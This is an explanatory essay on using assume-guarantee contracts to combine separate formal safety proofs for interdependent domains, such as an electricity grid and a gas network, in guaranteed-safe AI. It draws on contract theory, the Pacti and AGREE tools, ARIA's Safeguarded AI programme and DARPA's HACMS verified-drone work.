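# Assume-guarantee contracts for joining safety proofs across connected domains

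## Closed domains and the need to join their proofs

An assume-guarantee contract is a formal statement about one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee of what the part will do as long as the assumption holds. Computer scientists developed these contracts so they could check each concurrent program separately and still draw conclusions about all of them together. Engineers have since applied the idea to physical systems.

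Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in AI safety, would apply contracts to a harder problem. Its proponents want to run powerful AI systems inside bounded parts of the world, such as one electricity grid or one laboratory, and to prove for each part that the AI keeps it safe. A bounded part with its own mathematical model and safety proof is a *domain*. Domains affect one another, though. A laboratory stops when the power fails, and a grid runs short when its fuel does not arrive. Contracts might show whether the separate proofs still hold after someone connects the domains, and under what conditions.

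### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines this family of approaches by three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model. A *verifier* shows that the AI system meets the specification according to the model, ideally with a proof that anyone can recheck, or otherwise with a weaker guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. On a grid, the AI might propose tomorrow's schedule for the power stations. The verifier checks what the schedule could lead to in the model, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI arrived at it. The operators use the schedule only if the verifier finds no unacceptable outcome.

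A proof can cover every case in a model, including those no tester thought to try, but it covers nothing outside the model, and small modelling errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI's policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this bound falls to 37 percent after a thousand hours, or about six weeks. With the same proof and an ε of one in a million, it is still 99.9 percent, so the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on the model's accuracy.

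A model can be trustworthy without being precise if it is an *overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. If all the behaviours in the model are safe, the real ones are too. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, illustrates this with a virus in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Predicting how often a patient will cough is hopeless, but Ammann argues that to guarantee the virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check whether any viral protein, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus in. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. This is a usual drawback of overapproximations, since a model that allows more behaviours is easier to trust but also leads us to reject more things that are safe.

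### Closing a domain

Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. Critics doubt that anyone can do this for the open world. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that people could write accurate enough models by hand for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and they look to machine learning to help in such cases. They note that hand-built models have worked where the operating environment is "known or controllable", as with the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars.

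Closing a domain means making more of its environment controllable. Engineers build a *closed domain* so that everything relevant to its safety either is in its model or enters through a declared *interface*, the list of variables through which the domain and its surroundings are assumed to affect each other. A laboratory's interface might consist of the power supply, deliveries, waste and one monitored data line, with walls, filters and locks to keep out everything else. The modeller then describes a short list of inputs instead of the whole outside world. Each input has a range that someone can measure, and the verifier has fewer behaviours to search.

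A closed domain can also become open again. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to run some of their connections over dedicated wires and now run them over the internet. A model built when the wires were dedicated has no variable for a remote intruder. Dalrymple suggested using a firewall with a formal proof of correctness, which would in effect close the domain again.

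Closure turns outside influences on a domain into named variables, but the domain is not isolated, because its neighbours still determine the values of those variables. An isolated grid would be easy to verify, but it would be useless because it could not take in fuel or deliver power.

### Many narrow applications

One objection to this approach is that guarantees in a few well-defined settings will hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Ammann replies that each application may be narrow, but the workflow for producing them is general, so their combined reach is wide if teams can build many of them across many contexts. Ammann thinks the approach suits domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. It is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on particular individuals' decisions.

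The supply of proofs is growing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that had previously taken experts years. Software is an easier case because compiled code runs on a processor whose behaviour is documented, and no comparable documentation exists for a grid or a supply chain. Still, if proofs become easier to produce, the number of separately verified domains could grow fast.

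But counting applications leaves out how they affect each other. Ammann's own list of infrastructure worth securing includes the power grid, water supplies, transport and supply chains, and each depends on some of the others. Ten domains make 45 pairs, and influence can also pass through chains of three or more. Each domain's proof depends on its neighbours behaving as its model allows. As AI spreads, it becomes harder to judge from experience whether they will, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn. A grid model fitted to decades of human-run gas supply may become inaccurate once another AI runs the gas supply. For many narrow guarantees to add up to a broad one, the proofs must also hold after the domains are connected, and Ammann's argument does not show that they do.

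The proponents had recognised that domains affect one another. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) asked for models that work across domains and gave two examples: a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. The plan therefore called for a modelling language in which people can build large models from smaller ones.

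Once the models are joined, the combined system still has to be proved safe. A verifier could in principle check a joint model of the grid and the epidemic from scratch, but the number of states multiplies with each added domain. Six domains with a thousand possible states each have 10¹⁸ joint states, and real domains have far more than a thousand. It would be much better to derive the joint result from the six existing proofs.

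*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses deriving a large proof from small ones, which computer scientists call compositional reasoning. In the process it describes, the engineer starts with a safety requirement for a whole AI system, breaks it into requirements on the components, and verifies those. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some components have no formal specification. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a car's vision network to recognise objects correctly, although one can specify that the car must not hit anything. They point to techniques from Seshia and colleagues that automatically infer how to divide a system into components and what contracts should hold between them. With separate domains, however, different organisations have already drawn the boundaries and produced the proofs, and it may be nobody's job to write the specification for the whole.

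### Where ARIA's programme stands

The plan with the lockdown example comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme, with Dalrymple as its director. The original design had three strands, covering modelling and proof tools, the training of AI systems that a verifier can check, and applications. The goal was a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or supply chains. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

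ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025 it stopped the machine-learning strand, just before applications for the strand's main phase closed. Dalrymple had told ARIA that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand to the tools. It then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let the first round of projects finish. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team on one of these projects, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

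Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change not only to the pace of AI but also to the lower likelihood of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards. The programme now aims at cybersecurity first, and at energy, transport and supply chains later, as the tools mature. ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. According to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, a further call opened on 4 September 2026, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and its first applicants were due to hear by 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call before then.

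So a demonstration with two connected physical domains looks unlikely within the programme's lifetime. The cybersecurity work is still relevant to closure, because verified software can stop intruders from bypassing the declared interface. Work on the theory of composition also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work by David Jaz Myers on a mathematical theory of systems and by Matteo Capucci on languages for specifying them. Their joint paper on assume-guarantee reasoning about stability is on the new thesis's reading list. Ammann's thesis adds that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to check. This applies directly to connected domains.

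### Two networks that supply each other

An electricity grid and a gas network are a minimal example of the difficulty. Gas-fired power plants supply the grid, and the grid powers the compressors that push gas through the pipes, including the pipes to those plants. Let *x* be the shortfall of electricity as a percentage of demand, and *y* the shortfall of gas, measured the same way. A shortfall of 0 means that all demand is met, and 100 means that nothing is delivered.

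Each network is a *component*, which is any part that has its own contract, from a valve controller to a whole domain. A component's *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it. The grid's environment includes the weather, the customers and the gas network, and the gas network's environment includes the grid. The interface between the two networks consists of just *x* and *y*. This is a drastic simplification, since real operators also care where a shortage occurs and how long it lasts, and real joint failures of gas and electricity have been more complicated than two numbers can describe.

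Both networks have some slack. Grid operators keep spinning reserves, which are plants that run below full output so they can make up a sudden loss at once, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* explains. A small *y* therefore need not produce any *x*, but a large one will, and then the compressors slow down and *y* gets worse.

Engineers might want to prove that the electricity shortfall in this pair never exceeds 10 percent. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such proofs, this is a *safety property*, a claim that nothing bad ever happens. If it fails, one can point to the moment of failure. Engineers might also want to prove that full supply eventually returns after any outage. This is a *liveness property*, a claim that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the power may still come back later. Adding a six-hour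 deadline would make it a safety property, since a clock could then show that it had failed. People in AI safety use the word "safety" more loosely, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that they mean by it the most important requirements on an AI system in general.

The standard way to prove a safety property is to find an *invariant*, a condition that, once true, stays true. If the invariant holds at the start and rules out the bad event, the event never happens. For the grid, the obvious candidate is that *x* is at most 10. But whether this stays true from one step to the next depends on *y*, which the grid's engineers do not control.

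Suppose the grid engineers prove a limit on the power shortage *x*, using a model in which gas always arrives. The gas engineers likewise prove that the gas shortage *y* never exceeds 10, using a model in which power always arrives. Both proofs can be correct. Then a pipeline fault raises *y* to 4, which is within the gas engineers' limit. The grid's model has no state with a gas shortage, so its proof no longer limits *x*. Once *x* rises above zero, the gas network's proof no longer applies either.

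## What a contract states and how contracts combine

Both proofs place the assumption of perfect supply inside the model, where the other team is unlikely to look for it. An assume-guarantee contract states the supply condition in the claim itself. Suppose the grid engineers now prove that the electricity shortfall *x* never exceeds 6 percent as long as the gas shortfall *y* never exceeds 8. The gas engineers prove that *y* never exceeds 8 as long as *x* never exceeds 6. The pipeline fault that raised *y* to 4 is now within the grid's assumption. Each contract guarantees exactly what the other assumes, but the two contracts alone don't imply that the connected pair is safe.

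### From programs to physical systems

Claims of this form come from program verification. In the logic that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s, a claim about a program means that if a precondition holds when the program starts, a postcondition holds when it finishes. Bertrand Meyer later turned this into a method for programmers called design by contract. For example, whoever calls a square-root routine has to supply a number that isn't negative, and the routine then has to return its square root.

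A grid runs indefinitely, and its operators care about how it behaves throughout. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, note that traditional preconditions and postconditions leave out quantities that vary continuously over time. Contracts for physical systems instead use assumptions and guarantees that can describe such quantities.

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) traces these contracts to several earlier ideas. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out how to combine specifications that separate a component's duties from its environment's. Werner Damm proposed that a component's description should list its assumptions about its context and how much confidence each one deserves. In the late 2000s, Albert Benveniste and co-authors developed contracts for systems that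 mix software with physical parts. One aim was to ease dealings between companies and their suppliers. A carmaker could give a supplier a contract and know, before anyone had built the part, that it would work with the rest of the car.

The monograph *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory of contracts. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, develops the operations on contracts into an algebra.

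### Behaviours, assumptions and guarantees

The definitions use only sets. A *behaviour* is one complete history of every variable, which for the two networks means the values of *x* and *y* at every moment from the start. Let 𝓑 be the set of all conceivable behaviours. A property is a subset of 𝓑. For example, the property "*x* ≤ 6" contains the histories in which the electricity shortfall never exceeds 6 percent. A component is also a set of behaviours, those it can display. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a joint history has to be possible for both.

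A contract is a pair of properties, C = (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. An environment E is acceptable if all its behaviours lie in A. A component M *implements* the contract if it delivers G in every acceptable environment:

M ∩ E ⊆ G for every E ⊆ A.

This is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is everything in 𝓑 outside A, so every behaviour of the component must either satisfy the guarantee or fall outside the assumption.

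Replacing G by G ∪ ¬A puts the contract into *saturated* form. This changes neither the acceptable environments nor the implementations, but it gives each contract a single standard form. The formulas below all apply to saturated contracts. The grid's original contract has the assumption *y* ≤ 8 and the guarantee *x* ≤ 6, so its saturated guarantee is "*x* ≤ 6 or *y* > 8".

Under the saturated form, the contract permits even a nationwide blackout if the gas fails, for example if *y* reaches 8.1. The order of events doesn't matter, so the contract also permits a blackout on Monday if the gas shortage comes on Tuesday. This is because a behaviour is a whole history, and one moment that violates the assumption puts the whole history outside it.

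### Refinement and conjunction

Contracts change over a system's lifetime, and engineers need to know when they can swap one for another without redoing the proofs around it. A contract C *refines* a contract C′, written C ≼ C′, when

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

The refined contract accepts at least the environments the old one accepted and allows no behaviour the old one ruled out. Suppose the grid operator installs batteries and can now promise *x* ≤ 4 as long as *y* ≤ 12. This contract refines the original, so everyone who relied on the old promise can still rely on it.

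The comparison works only on saturated contracts. Suppose a grid tolerates *y* up to 12 and guarantees *x* ≤ 6 while *y* ≤ 8, but only *x* ≤ 9 otherwise. This contract refines the original guarantee of *x* ≤ 6, even though it sometimes lets *x* reach 9, because it lets *x* exceed 6 only where the original contract guaranteed nothing.

*Conjunction* combines several requirements on the same component. Its formula is

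C ∧ C′ = (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′).

Under the conjunction of two contracts, a component must keep each promise whenever that promise's own assumption holds. The grid operator could use this to deal with the blackout at 8.1 percent by adding a second contract that promises *x* ≤ 15 as long as *y* ≤ 20. The grid would then have to keep *x* at or below 6 when the first contract's assumption holds, and at or below 15 for all other gas shortfalls up to 20 percent. Incer and colleagues distinguish conjunction from *merging*, in which the component must keep its promises only when all the assumptions hold together.

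These formulas are short but easy to get wrong. Kastenbaum and colleagues wrote the theory in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and showed that the set formulas agree with the more abstract definitions behind them. Their article swaps the union and the intersection in the formula for conjunction, but the machine-checked version in the Coq code is correct.

### Composition and the four cases

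*Composition* gives the contract for two connected components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined contract's guarantee is the conjunction of the two components' guarantees. Its assumption is the conjunction of their assumptions, relaxed to allow any behaviour that would violate one of the saturated guarantees. Such behaviour can't occur if both components meet their contracts, so the environment doesn't need to prevent it.

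A laboratory connected to the grid shows why the relaxation is useful. Suppose the laboratory's contract guarantees that its pathogens stay contained as long as *x* ≤ 10. The two original assumptions are then *y* ≤ 8 and *x* ≤ 10. But the grid keeps *x* at or below 6 when *y* ≤ 8, so the second assumption holds whenever the first does. The grid and laboratory together contain the pathogens as long as *y* ≤ 8, and anyone who connects them to a gas supply doesn't need to check *x*.

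The grid and the gas network rely on each other. There are four possible cases, depending on whether each shortfall ever exceeds its limit.

| Electricity | Gas | Grid's contract | Gas network's contract | Do both contracts allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 6 | *y* ≤ 8 | assumption holds, promise kept | assumption holds, promise kept | yes |
| *x* ≤ 6 | *y* > 8 | assumption fails, nothing owed | assumption holds, promise broken | no |
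| *x* > 6 | *y* ≤ 8 | assumption holds, promise broken | assumption fails, nothing owed | no |
| *x* > 6 | *y* > 8 | assumption fails, nothing owed | assumption fails, nothing owed | yes |

The contracts rule out a failure of one network alone, but not a failure of both, which the engineers most wanted to exclude. If both fail, each failure breaks the assumption in the other network's contract, so neither contract is violated.

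For these two contracts, the composition formula gives the guarantee "both limits hold or neither does" and the assumption "the two limits do not both fail". Together they imply safety. But the assumption is supposed to be a condition on the outside world, and here it is about *x* and *y*, which the two networks determine between themselves. The engineers would therefore have to assume what they wanted to prove.

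Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, show that the problem is general. They consider any number of connected subsystems, each with a promise about itself and assumptions about its neighbours, and ask when the contracts alone imply that every promise holds. They do so if and only if every promise is at least as strong as what the neighbours assume and no chain of reliance leads back to where it started. The two networks meet the first condition exactly but fail the second. The proof extends the last row of the table to longer cycles. If every subsystem around the cycle breaks its promise, every contract still holds, because each subsystem's assumption about its predecessor is false.

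In this theorem, a subsystem relies on its neighbour only if the neighbour is physically able to break the assumption. If the gas network had enough storage and diesel-driven compressors to keep *y* within 8 during any blackout, the grid's assumption could never fail and there would be no cycle. Engineers could also remove the cycle by treating both networks as one component, but they would then need the joint model that separate proofs were meant to avoid. For this reason, Kanno and colleagues regard the grouping as a design choice. Large groups take more computation, while small ones have to allow for more uncertainty about their neighbours, which makes their controllers more cautious.

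The theorem depends only on what the contracts state. Joint collapse may still be impossible for another reason, usually timing. If each network can fail only after the other has, neither can fail first.

### The contract of a missing part

Often one component already exists and the whole system has to meet a requirement. The *quotient* is the least demanding contract for the part that is still missing. If C = (A, G) is the requirement on the whole and C₁ = (A₁, G₁) the contract of the existing component, then

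C / C₁ = (A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)).

A component implements this contract exactly when adding it to any implementation of C₁ gives a system that meets C. Benveniste and co-authors wrote in their review of the field that no quotient was known for assume-guarantee contracts. *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, by Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, then gave a general formula with a proof. In their reading, the new component may rely on the whole system's assumptions and on the existing component's guarantees. It must provide the whole system's guarantees and ensure that the existing component's assumptions hold.

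For the two networks, suppose the whole system must keep *x* ≤ 6 and *y* ≤ 8 with no assumptions about its environment, and let the grid be the existing component. Then A is all of 𝓑, and G₁ is "*x* ≤ 6 or *y* > 8". Putting these into the formula gives the gas network an unconditional guarantee of *y* ≤ 8, so it must hold its limit even during a blackout. The contract that the gas engineers proved does not require this, so it is too weak. The quotient turns the failure of the composed proof into a specification that an engineer could give to whoever designs the missing part, including an AI system.

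The quotient makes the new component as easy to build as possible by assuming that the existing one always meets its guarantee. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also derive the opposite extreme, which they call the lower quotient. It describes a component that keeps the whole system within its requirement as far as possible even if the existing component fails to meet its guarantee. In the example, the new component would have to keep both *x* and *y* within their limits by itself. A backup generator could reasonably be required to do this, though it would be a strange requirement for a gas network. Every contract between the two extremes also gives the best result possible with the existing component, so a designer can choose how much to rely on that component.

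### Computing with contracts

In practice the formulas produce long, unreadable contracts. The composed contract for the laboratory and the grid, for instance, still contains *x*, although outsiders no longer need it, and every further composition makes the expressions longer. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of the same name that keeps contracts short. A contract in Pacti has input variables, output variables, a list of assumptions about the inputs and a list of guarantees about the inputs and outputs. In the first version, every assumption and guarantee was a linear inequality, such as *x* ≤ 6 or *x* ≤ 0.5*y* + 2.

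When Pacti composes two contracts, it eliminates the variables that only connect the two components. One of the small examples has two buffers in series. The first buffer assumes that its input *i* is at most 2 and guarantees an output *o* no larger than *i*. The second assumes that *o* is at most 1 and guarantees an output *o*′ no larger than *o*. To eliminate *o*, Pacti looks for a condition on *i* that ensures the second buffer's assumption holds. Since *o* ≤ *i*, the condition *i* ≤ 1 is enough. The composed contract then assumes *i* ≤ 1 and guarantees *o*′ ≤ *i*.

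Eliminating variables usually loses some information, so Pacti approximates in the safe direction. For composition, it may return a weaker contract than the exact one, because any system that meets the exact contract also meets the weaker one. For the quotient, it may return a stronger contract, since a component that meets it also meets the exact quotient. To check refinement, Pacti uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to test quickly whether one region bounded by flat surfaces lies inside another.

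Pacti would return an error if given the grid and gas contracts, because it does not compose two contracts when each component's output is the other's input and both assumptions depend on those inputs. Given the table above, this seems the right response. But connected infrastructure has many such pairs, and Pacti cannot help with them unless someone first breaks the cycle.

Where reliance runs one way, Pacti can produce specifications that nobody would have known how to write. In one case study, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk. Dalrymple and colleagues had used a car's vision network as their example of a component without a formal specification. The Pacti team set the probability of safe behaviour that the whole car had to achieve at each distance. They then took the contracts of the three controllers that handle a pedestrian, another object or an empty crosswalk, and computed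 the quotient. This gave the share of pedestrians the vision system must recognise: at least 95.7 percent at the closest distance considered, falling to 60 percent further away. A test can check these percentages, although they do not define correct vision and they depend on controller contracts that the team estimated from sampled calculations.

Pacti's linear contracts don't represent time, so they can't state that power eventually returns. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) extended the program to a restricted temporal logic called GR(1). Its formulas state what holds at the start, what always holds and what keeps recurring, which covers invariants and some liveness properties. When GR(1) can't express an exact result, the program approximates it, again in the safe direction.

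Their test case is an emergency brake. An earlier design assumed that urgent danger clears again and again, and that the milder warning condition does too. Traffic that alternates forever between urgent danger and a warning satisfies both assumptions, yet the car never gets to move. Narter and colleagues therefore assumed that the road is free of both at once, again and again. The computation can also be slow. In one family of synthetic problems, eliminating two true-or-false variables took 0.06 seconds and eliminating six took 27 seconds. With eight, the program was still running after ten minutes. On linear arithmetic, it took less than a second with up to eight variables.

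### Composed proofs in aircraft

Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal proofs could make vehicles hard to hack. The aircraft team had a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A Red Team of professional penetration testers first attacked the original versions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the testers cut the quadcopter off from its operator in mid-flight and flew it themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they compromised the helicopter's computers in less than an hour.

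A tool called AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, composed the contracts. Engineers describe the vehicle's hardware and software in a modelling language and attach a contract to each component. AGREE then tries to prove the contract of the whole from the contracts of its parts, and it can repeat this at every level, down to single processes. If it can't find a proof, it produces a scenario in which all the parts satisfy their contracts but the whole does not. Engineers have to write the contract of the whole themselves, whereas Pacti computes it.

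For the helicopter, the team used AGREE to model and check a protocol by which several ground stations share control of several aircraft. One station may have permission only to point the camera, while another can set the route. The team verified that the aircraft acts on a message only if the station that sent it has sufficient authority, and that it grants authority only where the mission's permissions allow.

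AGREE assumes that the lowest-level contracts hold. Engineers have to establish these by other means, such as model checking or testing, so a composed proof is only as reliable as that evidence. The team also needed reasons to believe that the real machine matched the model. They rewrote critical code in a language that excludes common memory errors, and generated the final software directly from the architecture model. On the mission computers, which exchange data with outside systems, they installed seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof that programs can communicate only over declared connections. This isolates programs much as walls and filters isolate a closed laboratory. Designing and building seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more, though Claude's proofs about open-source libraries suggest that such proofs now take less work.

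Fisher and colleagues report proofs that the software of the first high-assurance quadcopter was free of memory errors that attackers commonly exploit and that it dropped every message that was malformed or unauthenticated. The team also proved liveness, meaning that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect its motors.

The Red Team then had six weeks with the full source code and could not break in remotely. In the next round, the testers got administrator rights on the part of the computer that ran the camera software, to simulate an attacker who had already compromised it. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of their compartment, and the quadcopter flew on normally. In the final demonstrations, the helicopter withstood attacks from an infected maintenance device plugged into a USB socket and from camera software that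 tried to change its route. In 2021, DARPA let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention attack the quadcopter, and nobody took it over, Air Force Magazine reported. The six-week tests are stronger evidence because those attackers had the design documents and plenty of time.

Composed proofs succeeded here, but under favourable conditions. A single project controlled the architecture, could rewrite components that were hard to verify, and had an operating system to enforce the interface. Fisher and colleagues conclude that verifying an existing system is harder than developing one together with its proof. Electricity grids and gas networks, however, already exist and usually have different owners.

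The proofs also left out a lot. The team assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so an attacker who steals that user's identity can do the same. The proofs don't cover jamming of the radio link, and DARPA assumed the hardware was correct. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. Most of the tool that generated the final software was also unverified. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack that threatens drones built in the HACMS style.

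The effect of such omissions is easier to see in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, which Fisher and colleagues discuss alongside seL4. Researchers tested a range of C compilers on random programs and found 325 bugs. They found errors in the middle stages of translation in the other compilers, but none in six years of processor time in CompCert, whose proof covered those stages. The bugs they found in CompCert were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware.

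## When two domains rely on each other's promises

The grid guarantees *x* ≤ 6 as long as *y* ≤ 8, and the gas network guarantees *y* ≤ 8 as long as *x* ≤ 6. Computer scientists call it *circular reasoning* when each component's guarantee discharges the other's assumption. They often use proofs of this form, and many are valid, even though concluding that both limits hold seems to beg the question, since each limit rests only on the other. Whether such a proof is valid depends on when each component has to keep its promise, which the contracts so far don't specify.

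### Two programs that copy each other

If one component satisfies property P whenever Q holds, and another satisfies Q whenever P holds, it does not follow in general that the two together satisfy both. Maier gives a counterexample in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*. Let both components be free to do anything, and let P and Q be the same property, for instance that the lights stay on. Each premise then becomes "if the lights stay on, the lights stay on", which is true even though nothing in either component keeps the lights on.

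*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses two small programs to show that circular reasoning from mutual promises is sometimes valid and sometimes not. One program controls a variable *c* and the other a variable *d*. Both variables start at 0, and each program repeatedly copies the other's variable into its own. Each program guarantees that its variable is always 0, assuming that the other's always is. The circular conclusion that both variables are always 0 is correct. Each program also guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1, assuming that the other's eventually does. But it would be wrong to conclude that both eventually become 1, because both stay at 0.

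The promise "always 0" is a safety property, so a program can break it only at some particular moment. Whichever program changed its variable first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract forbids. The promise "eventually 1" is a liveness property, and there is no particular moment at which a program breaks it. Abadi and Lamport call its violations "sins of omission".

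### One step longer than the assumption

To use this argument for the two networks, the engineers need contracts that mention time. Let *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ be the shortfalls in hour *n*. Suppose that gas already in the pipes keeps the power plants running for an hour after deliveries drop, and that batteries keep the compressors running for an hour after the power drops. The engineers can then prove stronger contracts:

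- Grid: *x*₀ ≤ 6, and if *y*₀, …, *y*ₙ ≤ 8, then *x*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 6.
- Gas network: *y*₀ ≤ 8, and if *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ ≤ 6, then *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 8.

Each network must now keep its guarantee one hour longer than its assumption has held. Both limits hold in hour 0. If both have held up to hour *n*, then both assumptions have too, so both guarantees cover hour *n* + 1. By induction, both limits hold for ever. A network can now break its guarantee only after the other has failed, so neither can fail first and they can't fail in the same hour. This rules out the joint failure that the original whole-history contracts allowed.

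Abadi and Lamport argue that the same components can meet the stronger contracts, even though these seem to demand more. A component could take advantage of the weaker, whole-history contract only if it knew in advance that its environment would break the assumption. An AI that schedules power stations may forecast gas shortages, but this wouldn't help it unless its forecasts were never wrong. If it cut the power on Monday because it expected a gas shortage on Tuesday, and the gas arrived after all, it would have broken even the weaker contract. If a contract instead required a component to keep its guarantee only as long as the assumption holds, and not a step longer, the component could take advantage of this only by reacting to its environment instantaneously.

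The idea of "one step longer" goes back to Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981). They studied programs that communicate only by messages and specified each program by a pair of assertions. A program must keep its guarantee up to the present message if its assumption held for all the earlier ones, so the proof is by induction on the number of messages. In his Oxford doctoral thesis that year, Cliff Jones developed a method for programs that interfere with one another. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), credit these two works with extending earlier proof methods for concurrent programs to assume-guarantee reasoning.

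In 1985 Amir Pnueli was the first to write assume-guarantee specifications in temporal logic, a language for statements about what always or eventually happens. His rule allowed circular proofs of safety properties. For liveness properties, he used a plain "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", which doesn't support circular proofs.

Abadi and Lamport added a general theorem that also covers liveness guarantees and variables hidden inside a component. It starts from the assumption about the outside world and the guarantees of all the components. If these together imply every component's assumption and the guarantee wanted for the whole system, then the system keeps that guarantee one step longer than the outside assumption holds. The engineer can use only the safety part of each guarantee to derive the components' assumptions, which keeps "eventually" promises out of the circular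 reasoning.

By 1994 they had applied the theorem only to toy examples, and they thought most projects could do without it. A team that specifies a component only to verify one particular system can describe the rest of that system directly. Separately verified domains are the less common case that needs the general form, because the grid's engineers may finish their proof before anyone knows which gas network the grid will depend on.

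### Bad starts, instant reactions and endless waiting

The induction proves that both shortfalls stay within their limits, provided they start within them. If somebody connects the two networks in an hour when *x* is 7 and *y* is 9, both assumptions are already false and neither contract guarantees anything. Two separate certificates issued on different days don't settle this, since both limits have to hold at the moment of connection. The same problem returns if a shock that the models leave out, such as a storm, pushes both shortfalls past their limits. The contracts then don't require either network to bring its shortfall back within the limit.

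The induction also needs a delay before one network's shortfall affects the other. If each network's shortfall depends on the other's in the same hour, the two shortfalls solve a pair of simultaneous equations, which may have several solutions. For example, both shortfalls could be 0, or *x* could be 50 and *y* could be 60, with each shortfall causing the other. Neither network fails first in the second solution, so the contracts can't exclude it.

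Control engineers call this an algebraic loop. *Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) describes it as a cycle of components none of which is *strictly causal*. A component is strictly causal if its output at each step doesn't depend on its input at that step. A single delay breaks the cycle. If a gas shortage affects the grid immediately, but a power shortage affects the gas network only an hour later, then *y* is within its limit now because *x* was within its limit an hour ago, and *x* is within its limit now because *y* is.

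Sharf and colleagues also use the delay to let a contract's assumption about a component's input at one step depend on the component's own outputs at earlier steps. The designers of a self-driving car can then assume that a human driver won't change lanes while the two cars are side by side, without assuming that the human never changes lanes. Neighbouring domains also respond to each other, and an assumption that ignores this would have to be much stricter or much less realistic.

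Mutual reliance on liveness promises (promises that something will eventually happen) fails even with a delay and a good start. Suppose that after a joint blackout the grid promises to restore supply once gas returns, and the gas network promises to restore supply once power returns. Both can stay down forever without breaking their promises.

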